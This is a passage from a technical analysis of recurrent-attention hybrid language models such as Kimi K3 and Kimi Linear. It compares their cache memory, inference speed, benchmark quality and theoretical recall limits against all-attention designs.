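The bottom row is the fairest estimate of what recurrence itself saves. The factor is 93/24 regardless of the size of an MLA entry. Using SGLang's figure of 1.125 KB per entry instead of 1 KB raises the all-MLA cache to about 105 GB and K3's cache by the same proportion.

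By the same reasoning, the share of layers that keep a cache limits how much memory any recurrent hybrid can save. If one layer in four keeps its cache, the cache shrinks at most fourfold. Zhang and colleagues report a matching reduction of up to 75 per cent for Kimi Linear, K3's smaller predecessor. If one layer in eight keeps its cache, as in Ling 2.5, the limit is eightfold. A model with no attention layers has no such limit.

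According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps the 69 recurrent layers but replaces MLA with sparse attention, in which each new token reads at most 2,048 earlier ones. The model still stores all the earlier tokens, so the memory calculation stays roughly the same, but the amount of data read changes a great deal. At K3's entry size, 2,048 entries come to about 2 MB per layer, while a recurrent layer reads and writes about 12.6 MB. A sparse layer also has to find the right 2,048 tokens in the whole text, a search that takes more work as the text gets longer. Even so, recurrence probably saves much less reading over sparse attention than over MLA.

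### When the fixed state takes more memory

A recurrent layer saves memory once the sequence is longer than the break-even length, which is the size of the layer's state in bytes divided by the bytes an attention layer would store per token.

In K3, one layer's state has 96 × 128 × 128 numbers. Rizwan and colleagues assume two bytes per number, which makes the state about 3.1 MB, the same size as 3,072 MLA entries of 1 KB each. But K3's state normally uses four bytes per number, since SGLang reports about 54 MB for each of eight chips, which matches the total only at four bytes. The break-even length is then about 6,100 tokens. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a post from the developers of vLLM, another program for running models, also puts one layer's state at roughly the size of the MLA cache for a few thousand tokens.

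Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the design saves memory only above about 8,000 tokens. However, they compare the state of the 69 recurrent layers with the cache of the 24 layers that still use attention, which K3 would have with or without recurrence. The recurrent layers save memory when their state is smaller than the cache those same layers would need if they used MLA.

The break-even length rises as the alternative compresses more. With four bytes per state value, it is 128 tokens against uncompressed attention in K3, about 1,000 against the shared heads in Llama-3-70B, and about 6,100 against MLA. Many everyday chatbot exchanges are shorter than 6,000 tokens, and for those K3's recurrent layers may use more memory than MLA layers would.

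The break-even length also depends on how memory is divided among chips. When K3 runs on eight chips, each chip can hold the state for only its own heads, an eighth of the total. An MLA entry serves all the heads, so in the simplest arrangement every chip holds a full copy of the MLA cache, and the break-even length falls to about 700 tokens. SGLang can also divide the MLA cache among the chips, which brings the break-even length back to several thousand tokens.

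Providers also store extra copies of the state. Many requests begin with text that the machine has already processed, such as earlier turns of a conversation. With an attention cache, a provider can reuse that work up to the point where the texts differ. A recurrent layer keeps no earlier states, so a provider can resume only from a point where it saved a copy. The deployment guide, SGLang's *Kimi K3*, budgets three to five copies of the state per request when providers reuse text this way. With five copies, the break-even length is five times as long. The guide also says that the memory for states limits how many requests K3 can handle at once. In one test with inputs of 8,192 tokens, the limit was 101 requests on a machine with eight B300 chips.

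On very long texts, saved copies of the state reduce the benefit further. In an example from vLLM, a copy is saved about every 32,000 tokens. If a provider kept all 32 copies from a million-token text at four bytes per number, they would take up about 13 GiB, over half as much as K3's attention cache. The memory advantage over an all-MLA model would fall from 3.9 times to about 2.5. Providers can save space by keeping fewer copies, which means repeating more of the prefill, or by storing the state less precisely, which means checking that accuracy has not suffered.

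### Why the whole model saves less than its attention layers

Most of the weights that a chip reads for each new token belong to feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Replacing attention with recurrence barely changes how much data the chip reads for these layers. If the cache makes up a tenth of what the chip reads, shrinking it fourfold reduces the total by only 7.5 per cent.

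Singh gives a formula for this effect. Let *s* be the length of the text, *c* the factor by which the cache shrinks, and *s*\* the length at which the chip reads as many bytes of cache as of weights. The greatest possible speed-up in decoding is

*c*(*s* + *s*\*) / (*s* + *c* × *s*\*)

For Llama-3-70B with a single user, *s*\* is about 427,000 tokens, so at 128,000 tokens a cache four times smaller speeds up decoding by a factor of only 1.21. With a batch of 32 users, *s*\* falls to about 13,400 tokens, and the same reduction in cache size at the same length speeds up decoding by a factor of about 3.1.

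The table applies this reasoning to a hypothetical version of Llama-3-70B in which 60 of the 80 layers use Kimi Delta Attention and 20 keep their normal attention. It also counts reading and writing the state, which Singh's formula leaves out. Weights and cache use two bytes per number, and the state uses four. The calculation assumes that decoding time is proportional to the number of bytes the chips read and write, and prefill time to the number of operations, with chunks of 64 tokens. It also assumes that all users have texts of the same length and that communication between chips takes no time.

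| Tokens | Memory per user, all attention | Memory per user, hybrid | Decode speed-up, 1 user | Decode speed-up, 32 users | Prefill speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1.3 GB | 0.6 GB | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| 32,000 | 10.5 GB | 2.9 GB | 1.05 | 1.98 | 1.20 |
| 128,000 | 41.9 GB | 10.7 GB | 1.21 | 3.01 | 1.68 |
| 1,000,000 | 328 GB | 82 GB | 2.10 | 3.83 | 3.10 |

At 4,000 tokens, the hybrid needs less than half the memory for earlier text but is barely faster, because reading the weights takes most of the time. At 32,000 tokens, the memory saving is close to its limit, but a single user would still hardly notice a difference in speed. The case with 32 users and a million tokens mainly illustrates the trend in speed-up. Such a setup is unlikely, since the all-attention model would need over 10 TB for its caches.

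K3 would usually gain less than this, because MLA has already made its cache small and because its weights are harder to share among users. K3 divides most of its feed-forward weights into groups called experts, with 896 in each layer, and each token uses 16 of them. Tokens for different users usually need different experts. If tokens chose experts evenly and at random, 32 users would need about 390 different experts in each layer, over 24 times as many as one user. The weights therefore remain a large part of the data read from memory until the batch is much bigger.

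K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token. Even at half a byte per weight, the chips would have to read 52 GB per token. With a single user, K3's recurrent layers could then make decoding at most about 1.15 times as fast as in an all-MLA version at 128,000 tokens of context, and 1.9 times as fast at a million. These limits assume that the chips divide both weights and cache evenly. If each of eight chips has to read its own full copy of the MLA cache, the limits rise to about 1.9 and 3.3.

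All these speed-ups assume the same number of users for each model. A provider with enough customers can instead use the memory it saves to serve more of them. Suppose that eight H100 chips, with 640 GB of memory in total, run the Llama-sized models from the table on texts of 128,000 tokens. The weights leave 500 GB free, which is enough for 11 users with the all-attention model and 46 with the hybrid. The chips read and write about 601 GB per step with the all-attention model and 646 GB with the hybrid, so each user waits only slightly longer with the hybrid. But each step produces 46 tokens instead of 11, so the hybrid's throughput is about 3.9 times as high. With a single user on the same texts, it would be only 1.21 times as high.

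When memory is very tight, the number of users a machine can serve can grow by a larger factor than the cache shrinks. A machine with room for 1.9 all-attention caches can serve only one user, but with a hybrid whose cache is 3.9 times smaller, it might serve seven. Zhang and colleagues report up to six times the decoding throughput for Kimi Linear at a million tokens. This is more than its fourfold smaller cache could provide at an equal batch size, and they attribute part of its speed at that length to larger batches.

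## Controlled comparisons of speed and overall quality

The calculated savings matter only if a recurrent hybrid is as good as the model it replaces. To find out, researchers have to train both designs on the same data, at the same size and with the same recipe, then compare their speed and test scores. Such trials are expensive, so most use small models. The best-known early figure came from a simpler test that measured only speed.

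### Mamba's fivefold claim

When Gu and Dao introduced Mamba in 2023, they reported about five times the throughput of a Transformer of similar size. They ran a Mamba model with 1.4 billion weights and a Transformer with 1.3 billion on one Nvidia A100 chip. Each model processed prompts of 2,048 tokens and generated 128 more tokens per prompt, in batches of up to 128 prompts. Most of the gain came from larger batches, which Mamba could run because it has no KV cache.

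The Transformer in this test was a weak baseline by current standards. It followed the design of GPT-3, in which every query head has its own keys and values, so its cache was several times larger than it would be if query heads shared them. It also ran on a general-purpose software library instead of a program built for fast serving. Mamba had no attention layers, while most developers of large models keep some. The comparison was reasonable in 2023, but it is a poor guide to what a recurrent hybrid saves over a modern attention model.

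### Kimi Linear and its all-attention twin

Kimi Linear provides much better evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same training settings. Each model has 48 billion weights and uses 3 billion of them for any one token. The first has MLA in every layer, which makes it a demanding baseline because MLA's cache is small. The other two have MLA in one layer out of four, and their remaining layers use Gated DeltaNet in one model and Kimi Delta Attention in the other. The version that Moonshot released to the public was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, so its scores are not part of this comparison.

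The table shows how many times faster Kimi Linear was than its all-MLA counterpart. Some of the figures come from the charts in *Kimi 线性* (2025), a Chinese translation of the report.

| Length of text | Prefill | Decode, one user | Decode, larger batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | About the same | – | About the same |
| 128,000 tokens | Faster | – | 4.0 times |
| 512,000 tokens | 2.3 times | 1.8 times | 5.7 times |
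| 1,000,000 tokens | 2.9 times | 2.2 times | 6.3 times |

The often-quoted "up to six times" is the bottom right-hand figure, which compares 11.48 milliseconds per token for the all-MLA model with 1.84 for Kimi Linear. Since larger batches don't shorten one user's wait, these times must measure throughput. A user working alone on the machine with a million-token text would see a speed-up of 2.2 times. The prefill speed-up of 2.9 times is close to the 3.1 calculated earlier for a Llama-sized hybrid at the same length, which suggests that simple operation counts give a fair estimate for very long prompts. For prompts of up to about 16,000 tokens, prefill took the same time in both models.

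Kimi Linear also scored higher on most tests. The first two rows below show scores after the models' main training, and the next three show scores after further training to follow instructions.

| Test | All MLA | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 57.1 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
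| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| LiveBench (mixed, regularly updated tasks) | 45.7 | 46.4 | 45.2 |
| Average of eight long-text scores, 128,000 tokens | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

The paper's abstract slightly overstates the results when it says that Kimi Linear beats full MLA by a sizeable margin on every task. Before instruction training, Kimi Linear scored higher on 13 of 14 tests and tied on the other. After instruction training it scored higher on 10 of 12, and on long texts only 5 of 8. With a single model of each design, a gap of half a point is hard to distinguish from luck. But the overall pattern is too lopsided to be luck, and it gives no sign that Moonshot sacrificed general quality for the extra speed.

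Kimi Linear's lead on long texts seems to depend on combining its recurrent layers with attention layers that have no position encoding. Attention by itself does not account for the order of tokens, so most models add information about each token's position. Zhang and colleagues left this out of Kimi Linear's attention layers and relied on the recurrent layers to encode order. A version they trained with a standard position encoding in the attention layers averaged 51.8 on long texts, slightly below the all-MLA model. The choice of recurrent layer also matters, since the Gated DeltaNet hybrid did worse than the all-MLA model on long texts.

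### Five designs at equal data and equal compute

Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, ran a broader comparison at Meta, with models of up to 3 billion weights and texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Their baseline was a Llama model with grouped-query attention, and their recurrent layers were Mamba-2. They built two kinds of hybrid. One alternates whole layers of attention and Mamba. In the other, some layers use attention in half of their heads and Mamba in the rest.

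The main comparison used models with about a billion weights and texts of 8,000 tokens. The researchers first trained every model on the same 60 billion tokens. They then trained the designs that needed less computation per token on more tokens, until each had used as much computation as the full-attention model. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

| Design | Cache or state at 8,000 tokens | Loss, equal data | Loss, equal compute | Average test accuracy, equal compute |
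|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, 16 layers | 256 MiB | 2.750 | 2.750 | 52.0% |
| Mamba only, 13 layers | 13 MiB | 2.758 | 2.736 | 53.5% |
| Hybrid, 2 attention and 11 Mamba layers | 43 MiB | 2.735 | 2.716 | 54.0% |
| Hybrid, 2 mixed and 11 Mamba layers | 38 MiB | 2.728 | 2.709 | 54.9% |

Both hybrids beat full attention in both comparisons, with a cache about one-sixth the size. At this length, each attention layer needs 16 MiB of cache and each Mamba layer about 1 MiB. A design that relied mostly on sliding-window attention also beat full attention and came close to the first hybrid, which makes it a possible substitute for recurrence.

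Bae and colleagues measured speed with batches of four users, 512-token prompts and total lengths from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. The hybrids generated text faster than the full-attention model, and their advantage grew with length. They also trained faster. At 8,000 tokens, the hybrids needed about 18 per cent fewer operations for the same data, and training time fell by nearly the same proportion, although they used slightly more memory during training.

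The quality advantage was less clear in models with experts, the design that Kimi K3 uses. When the researchers added experts to each model, the first hybrid had a loss of 2.653 and accuracy of 56.0 per cent, compared with 2.656 and 55.8 per cent for full attention. The full-attention model had more weights, 3.8 billion against 3.3 billion, which may explain part of the change. The mixed hybrid still led by about one point in accuracy.

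### How much attention a hybrid needs

If hybrids with very few attention layers performed just as well, recurrence could shrink the cache by far more than the factor of four achieved in Kimi Linear. To study this, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*. They tested six kinds of recurrent layer, with 3 to 24 recurrent layers for each full-attention layer or with no attention layers at all. The smaller models had 340 million weights and were trained on 20 billion tokens, while the larger ones had 1.3 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens. All used texts of 4,096 tokens.

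On six common tests of language and reasoning, the ratio of recurrent to attention layers hardly mattered. Most of the larger models scored between 55 and 57 per cent on average, while the Transformer scored 54.8. A Gated DeltaNet model with one attention layer for every 24 recurrent ones was among the best, at 56.5. But the main results show each kind of recurrent layer at its best ratio, alongside a single Transformer. Picking the best of several runs raises a score even when the designs are equally good, so the hybrids' lead of one or two points is probably somewhat inflated.

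Wang and colleagues nevertheless recommend only three to six recurrent layers per attention layer, because the models recalled details from a text less well when a smaller share of their layers used attention. At those ratios the cache is four to seven times smaller. They did not measure throughput, and they warn that their counts of operations do not translate directly into speed. For example, their model with the fewest operations still has to read about as much memory as others do, and its simple operations may leave much of a modern chip idle.

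Mixtures of recurrent and attention layers also did best in other trials. Zhang and colleagues used a small version of Kimi Linear to compare perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Perplexity was lowest, at 5.65, with three recurrent layers per attention layer. It was 5.70 with seven, 5.82 with fifteen and 5.77 with attention alone. Bae and colleagues found the lowest loss with equal numbers of attention and Mamba layers, but they recommend about five Mamba layers per attention layer because this raises the loss only from 2.725 to 2.735. They also found that the position of the attention layers matters, as hybrids with attention in the first layer did worse than models made entirely of either kind of layer. A poor result from one hybrid may therefore reflect its layout more than any weakness of recurrence.

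### Phi4-mini-Flash

Microsoft's Phi4-mini-Flash-Reasoning, a model with 3.8 billion weights, had the largest speedup in these trials. According to *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025), its decoding throughput is up to ten times that of the company's earlier Phi4-mini-Reasoning when prompts are 2,000 tokens long and answers are 32,000. Reasoning models often produce long answers because they write out many intermediate steps before reaching a conclusion.

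Recurrence is responsible for only part of that gain. The first half of the model combines Mamba layers with sliding-window attention and ends in one full-attention layer. The second half has no full KV cache of its own. Half of its sequence layers read the cache of that one attention layer, and the other half reuse the output of the last Mamba layer through a gate that takes little compute. Sharing one cache among many layers saves a lot of memory and doesn't require recurrence. The gates save more because half of the later sequence layers don't have to read the cache, but they need a Mamba layer to draw from. The headline test changed all of this at once, so a restriction on recurrence would lose developers less than the full factor of ten.

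Phi4-mini-Flash scored higher than the older model on tests of mathematics and science, even though Microsoft skipped the reinforcement learning it had used for the older model. Both models were trained on texts from the same collection, but their later training differed, so the scores cannot show how much of the improvement came from the architecture.

### Converting a finished Transformer

*Priming* describes a method from Amazon researchers for comparing designs with less training. They take a trained Transformer, identify the attention layers that matter least for exact recall of the text, and replace them with recurrent layers, copying the old weights wherever the two designs correspond. They then briefly train each new layer to imitate the one it replaced, and train the whole model for longer to predict text. Converting an 8-billion-weight model took fewer than 150 billion tokens, compared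 with 36 trillion for the original training.

The largest conversion replaced half of the attention layers in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with recurrent layers called Gated KalmaNet. This halved the cache, so a machine could serve about twice as many users at once. At 128,000 tokens, decoding throughput rose by a factor of 2.06, about what a halved cache should allow. Gated KalmaNet layers compute their output by repeated approximation, and a provider can cut the number of steps from 30 to 10 to make the model faster but slightly less accurate. The highest speed-up the paper reports is 2.3 times.

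The converted model also scored 3.8 points higher on reasoning tests than the original Qwen3-32B, but nearly all of that gain came from extra training rather than the recurrent layers. When the original Transformer received the same training without being converted, the hybrid scored within about 1 per cent of it. Many comparisons between published models lack this kind of control, so their differences in quality are weak evidence about architecture.

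### Cheaper inference and better training

Hybrids can offer two gains that descriptions often conflate. One is cheaper inference (running a finished model) at equal quality, and the other is better quality for the same training compute. *Priming* isolates the first, since its hybrid is no better than the matching Transformer but about twice as fast on long texts. Without recurrence, a developer would lose the first gain on every long request it served. Losing the second would mean paying more for each training run or accepting a slightly weaker model.

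The evidence for a training gain is less consistent. For Kimi Linear, Zhang and colleagues trained five sizes of each design, with between 0.65 and 1.7 billion weights in use per token, and fitted a curve to the losses. By their estimate, the all-MLA design needs about 1.16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. *Kimi 线性* gives the two curves, where *L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute in petaFLOP/s-days (one of these is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations):

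All MLA: *L* = 2.3092 × *C*^−0.0536

Kimi Linear: *L* = 2.2879 × *C*^−0.0527

Kimi Linear has the lower constant, but the all-MLA design has the slightly steeper curve, so Kimi Linear's advantage shrinks as *C* grows. The formulas give an advantage of 1.14 times at 10 petaFLOP/s-days, about 1.10 at 100, and about 1.06 at 1,000. The curves meet at around 30,000 petaFLOP/s-days, or 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is less than the largest developers use for one model. This long extrapolation from five small models is not very reliable, particularly since the exponents differ by only 0.0009. The researchers also tuned the training settings for MLA and reused them for Kimi Linear, which may have worsened Kimi Linear's results. Still, these data do not establish that the training gain persists at the largest scale.

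The trial at Meta suggests a larger gain. The first hybrid could have matched the full-attention model with roughly 30 per cent less compute, judging by how much it improved between its two training runs. The set-up probably explains part of the difference from Moonshot's estimate, because attention takes up a larger share of the computation in a small model trained on texts of 8,000 tokens than in Moonshot's trials, which used texts of 4,096.

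A model that learns faster also doesn't necessarily end up better. In the experiments behind Phi4-mini-Flash, Microsoft's researchers trained models with a billion weights on between 100 and 600 billion tokens. The Transformer did clearly worse than the hybrids throughout, but the fitted curves levelled off at almost the same loss, about 1.82, so the Transformer would catch up with unlimited data. When the researchers increased model size and data together, the fitted limits differed, at 0.64 for the Transformer and 0.58 for their hybrid. Both limits are far below any loss that models of this size reach, so the difference is only weak evidence that the hybrid would end up better.

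Figures for whole products can exaggerate the training gain much further. Moonshot says that it trained Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains that this figure combines the effects of Kimi Delta Attention, a new way of connecting layers, a sparser use of experts, and better data and training recipes. If recurrence contributed the factor of 1.16 measured for Kimi Linear, the other changes account for a factor of about 2.2, and developers could still use them under a rule against recurrence.

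### Comparing one recurrent layer with another

How well hybrids compare with Transformers can depend on which recurrent layer they use. In Moonshot's trial, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat the all-MLA model by only 0.7 points on MMLU-Pro, and Kimi Linear beat that hybrid by another 3.1. Amazon's *Priming* compared three kinds of layer in hybrids made from the same Transformer with the same data and settings. Gated KalmaNet did best on long-text reasoning, followed by Gated DeltaNet and then Mamba-2. Trials that used Mamba-2, such as Meta's, may therefore understate what newer layers can do.

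Yandex, the Russian technology company, chose Kimi Delta Attention for the 80-billion-weight hybrid described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). During development, it found that loss on held-out training text was a poor predictor of how its models would rank on practical tests, so a slight advantage in loss in the small trials may mean little on its own.

### Small models, interested authors and long texts

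None of these trials compares matched versions of a leading model at full size. Wang and colleagues tested models of up to 1.3 billion weights, and say their results may not hold above 10 billion weights or with texts of 128,000 tokens. Kimi Linear is larger, but it uses 3 billion weights per token, while Kimi K3 uses 104 billion. A second full training run to measure the effect of one kind of layer would be very expensive at that size, so developers have to extrapolate from small trials, and a regulator would too.

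Many of the trials were also run by people with an interest in the outcome. Moonshot invented Kimi Delta Attention, Amazon's researchers developed the conversion method they tested, and Microsoft's researchers compared their own hybrid with an older model. Some of Wang's co-authors had helped to develop MetaLA, a recurrent layer that updates its state in the same way as one their paper recommends. Inventors usually know how to get the best out of their own design and can choose which tests to emphasise. This is a reason to discount small differences in quality, though it counts in Moonshot's favour that it tuned the baseline's settings and not those of its own model. The speed measurements are easier to trust because they mostly match what would be expected from the size of the cache.

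The reported speed-ups depend mostly on the length of the text. Moonshot reported its 6.3-fold speed-up at a million tokens, but at 4,000 tokens Kimi Linear was no faster than the model it was compared with. Amazon measured its best speed-up at 128,000 tokens, the longest text its converted model was trained to handle. A company whose users mostly send short messages would therefore lose almost no speed by putting MLA in every layer, while one that runs coding agents over hundreds of thousands of tokens could need several times as many machines for the same work.

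## Recall and multi-step reasoning with a fixed-size memory

Coding agents would gain a lot of speed from recurrence, but they also have to recall exact details from much earlier in a text, such as a file path or an error code. A recurrent state can lose these details. Better training helps only up to a point, because a fixed-size memory can hold only a limited amount of information.

### The counting argument

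A memory of *b* bits has 2^*b* possible states. If a model could be given more than 2^*b* different texts, at least two of them must leave its memory in the same state, and it will then answer any question the same way whichever of the two it read.

Suppose a model reads a phone book of random ten-digit numbers and is then asked for one of them. Each number contains about 33.2 bits of information, because there are ten billion possibilities. A recurrent state of 1,000 values of 32 bits each has 32,000 bits, so it can hold at most 963 phone numbers, even if it uses no bits for the names. If the book has 1,000 entries, the model will almost certainly get some wrong. Because the question comes after the book, the model can't know which entries are safe to drop as it reads. A KV cache avoids this limit only because it grows with the length of the book.

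Real models have much larger states. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7 billion weights. The state of a single Gated DeltaNet layer in that model holds about 550,000 16-bit values, enough in principle to store 266,000 phone numbers. The states of Kimi K3's recurrent layers total about 3.5 billion bits. A text of a million tokens contains at most about 17 million bits, so K3's state could hold all of it many times over.

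The counting argument therefore sets a limit that K3 never reaches. A more practical limit is the roughly 128 associations that each head can keep distinct. K3's 6,624 recurrent heads could hold about 850,000 associations in total, but only if no two heads store the same association.

### Copying and joint recall

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turned the counting argument into a theorem about copying. If a text consists of *L* random tokens from an alphabet of *D*, and the state can take |*S*| forms, the chance of an error in the copy is greater than

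1 − |*S*| / *D*^*L*

A recurrent model copying random text fails more than half the time if its state is more than one bit too small to store the text. The proof holds for any number of weights, any amount of computation and any update rule, so a better-designed recurrent layer with the same size of state would have the same limit. A two-layer Transformer, however, can copy very long random texts by finding where the last few tokens occurred earlier and outputting the token that followed them.

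The theorem assumes random text and a perfect copy, but ordinary text is easier to compress, and users rarely want all of it back. The theorem also does not show whether a model with enough memory learns to use it, and in the experiments the recurrent models mostly did not. Jelassi and colleagues gave phone books to trained models and asked for one number. Once the book had 70 entries or more, a Transformer with 410 million weights beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Seventy phone numbers contain only about 2,300 bits, so Mamba failed with far less information than its memory could in principle hold.

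The order of the material also mattered. When small recurrent models received the search key before the text, they found the matching item even in texts longer than any in their training. With the key first, they could ignore everything that did not match. Putting the question before a long document may therefore improve a recurrent model's answers, although the experiment used only artificial strings.

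Facts often depend on context. For example, which side of the road people drive on depends on the country. *Overcoming Long-Context Limitations of State-Space Models via Context-Dependent Sparse Attention* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls the task of recovering such facts joint recall. By the same counting argument, a purely recurrent model needs a state that grows in proportion to the number of facts. But if the recurrent layer is followed by an attention layer that selects tokens by their content, the state only has to grow with the logarithm of that number. The recurrent layer can keep track of which country the text is discussing, and attention can search for the country and the fact together. With a fixed attention pattern, such as a sliding window, the state must again grow in proportion to the number of facts.

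*Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar advantage for hybrids on selective copying. In this task, the latest number in a text specifies how far back from the end to copy, so the answer for "p q #2 r s t" is "s". If the number can be as large as N, a purely recurrent model has to store the last N tokens. A sliding-window model needs windows that reach back to the latest number, which may be anywhere in the text. In a hybrid, a Mamba layer can carry the number forward while a short attention window retrieves the token.

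In the experiments, hybrids with about 2,000 weights learned the task perfectly, while models of a single type reached only about 90 per cent with six times as many weights. Putting the attention layer first removed the hybrids' advantage. The tasks were artificial, though, and the theorem about attention concerns how much memory it needs, not whether it can do the task. A full-attention layer has access to the whole text, so it meets the memory requirement, but it needs the usual large cache.

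### Chains of lookups

To find the birthplace of someone's father, a model must first find the father and then look up where he was born. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a formal version of this problem, with the number of steps set by *L*. A Transformer with *L* + 1 full-attention layers can solve it, but a hybrid with *L* − 1 full-attention layers cannot, even with 2^(3*L*²) recurrent layers after each of them. For *L* = 2, three full-attention layers are enough, but one full-attention layer followed by 4,096 recurrent layers is not. The proof covers Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and any other layer with a recurrent state.

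However, the theorem applies only when

heads × head size × bits per value ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*−2))

where *n* is the length of the text. For *L* = 2, the right-hand side is *n*^(1/1024). Even if the left-hand side were only 2, the text would need at least 2^1024 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The result describes what happens as texts grow without limit and rules out nothing at a million tokens. Ye and colleagues themselves call the task theoretical and say that its practical implications need testing.

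The theorem's count also includes only full-attention layers. A hybrid with as many of these as a given Transformer should be able to do at least as well, because its recurrent layers can pass information through unchanged. K3 has full attention in 24 of its 93 layers, so any loss would be relative to a version with full attention in all 93.

The limit also applies only to steps within a single pass through the model. Ye and colleagues cite a proof that a single-layer Transformer can solve the same task if it writes out intermediate steps. A reasoning model can find the father, write down his name and use it in the next lookup. Writing out steps does not help a purely recurrent model if the name is no longer in its memory.

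Eitan, Yehudai and Maron (2026), in *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval*, proved a much milder limit for a single hybrid block, which has one full-attention layer with recurrent layers before and after it. The block can chain two lookups in tables of *n* entries only if its capacity grows at least as fast as √*n*. An ordinary block's capacity is its width times the bits per value times one more than the number of recurrent layers after the attention layer. With a width of 4,096, 16-bit values and three such layers, that is about 262,000. If the unknown constant in the proof is around one, the limit would matter only for tables of about 69 billion entries or more.

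Trained models had trouble much sooner. On artificial tasks, existing hybrid designs with one such block struggled as soon as a question required more than one lookup. Eitan and colleagues then let the later layers follow links through the attention layer's cache. With up to four links, the new design was almost perfect on chains of the same length. Some of the weakness may therefore come from how hybrids use their cache, which developers could improve without adding full-attention layers.

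These tests used much smaller models than any commercial hybrid, and commercial hybrids have many blocks. But the Chinese developer MiniMax found weaknesses in multi-step reasoning when it scaled up its own hybrid. Replacing recurrence with sliding windows would not avoid the theoretical limit, because Eitan and colleagues' definition of a recurrent layer includes sliding-window attention.

### Recall at different layer ratios

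RULER tests whether a model can find items hidden in a long text, follow chains of variables, pick out common words and answer questions. Wang and colleagues ran it on their 1.3-billion-parameter models, using texts of up to 4,096 tokens. The averages below cover four kinds of recurrent layer, and the last column shows Gated DeltaNet alone.

| Recurrent layers per attention layer | KV cache compared with a Transformer | Average RULER score | Gated DeltaNet |
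|---|---|---|---|
| No attention layers | None | 0.256 | 0.356 |
| 24 | 1/25 | 0.338 | 0.341 |
| 12 | 1/13 | 0.340 | 0.352 |
| 6 | 1/7 | 0.390 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.397 | 0.436 |
| Transformer | 1 | 0.423 | 0.423 |

Recall improves as the share of attention layers rises. Wang and colleagues write that it nearly doubles when the ratio of recurrent to attention layers falls from 24-to-1 to 3-to-1, but their own averages rise by only 17 per cent. The results are also noisy. DeltaNet, for example, scored higher at 24-to-1 than at 12-to-1 or 6-to-1.

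The Transformer was also a weak baseline. It scored only 0.56 at finding a single hidden item, while the best Gated DeltaNet hybrid scored 0.88. The Transformer did better at answering questions, with 0.41 against 0.30. On chains of variables, the Transformer and the best hybrid of each kind all scored below 0.25, so the experiment provides little evidence about multi-step reasoning.

Bae and colleagues hid a random seven-digit number in texts of up to 14,000 tokens and asked their one-billion-parameter models to find it. The models had trained on texts of 8,000 tokens. Mamba had trouble when the number was far back, and the sliding-window model had trouble when it was outside the window. The Transformer failed almost completely beyond 8,000 tokens. Hybrids with about five Mamba layers per attention layer did well up to about 12,000 tokens.

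The researchers also trained the models further on practical tasks. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, Mamba scored 36.5, compared with 51.9 for the Transformer and 51.7 for the hybrid that alternates whole layers. On summarising government reports, Mamba scored 13.1, the Transformer 20.6 and the hybrid 19.6. Mamba had a slightly lower loss than the Transformer after the same amount of training computation, so a model can predict text well on average and still be seriously weak at recall.

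Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 allow a comparison at a larger scale. Olmo 3 uses full attention in a quarter of its layers and sliding windows of 4,096 tokens in the rest. Merrill and colleagues replaced the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet to make Olmo Hybrid, so both models have the same share of full attention. The table shows their RULER scores as percentages.

| Length of text | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid, same method for long texts | Olmo Hybrid, no position encoding |
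|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 8,000 tokens | 89.3 | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| 16,000 tokens | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 32,000 tokens | 78.9 | 84.7 | 86.2 |
| 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

Olmo 3 did better at 4,000 tokens, where a sliding window covers the whole text, but the hybrid did better at longer lengths. Merrill and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's 14-point lead at 64,000 tokens, but more than half of it depends on removing the position encoding, and the lead is 6 points when both models use the same method. This is still some evidence that recurrence is more useful than sliding windows when a model keeps a fixed amount of full attention, though it doesn't show that a hybrid recalls more than a model with full attention in every layer.

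There is the least evidence for the text lengths at which recurrence saves the most. Rizwan and colleagues note that Moonshot reports K3's benchmark scores at up to a million tokens, but not the diagnostics that would show how evenly the model uses a text that long.

### Keeping track of changes

Some recurrent layers are better suited than attention to state tracking, which means keeping track of a situation as it changes step by step. In a shell game, for example, a player can follow a ball hidden under one of several cups by updating its position after every swap. Computer programs that repeatedly exchange the values of variables pose the same problem, because the final values depend on every exchange and on their order.

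A recurrent layer can apply each swap as it arrives. A Transformer processes all the swaps in parallel, in a fixed number of layers, so it cannot reliably track arbitrarily long sequences of swaps if a standard conjecture in complexity theory, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, is true. Roughly, the conjecture is that some problems need a number of parallel steps that grows with the size of the input.

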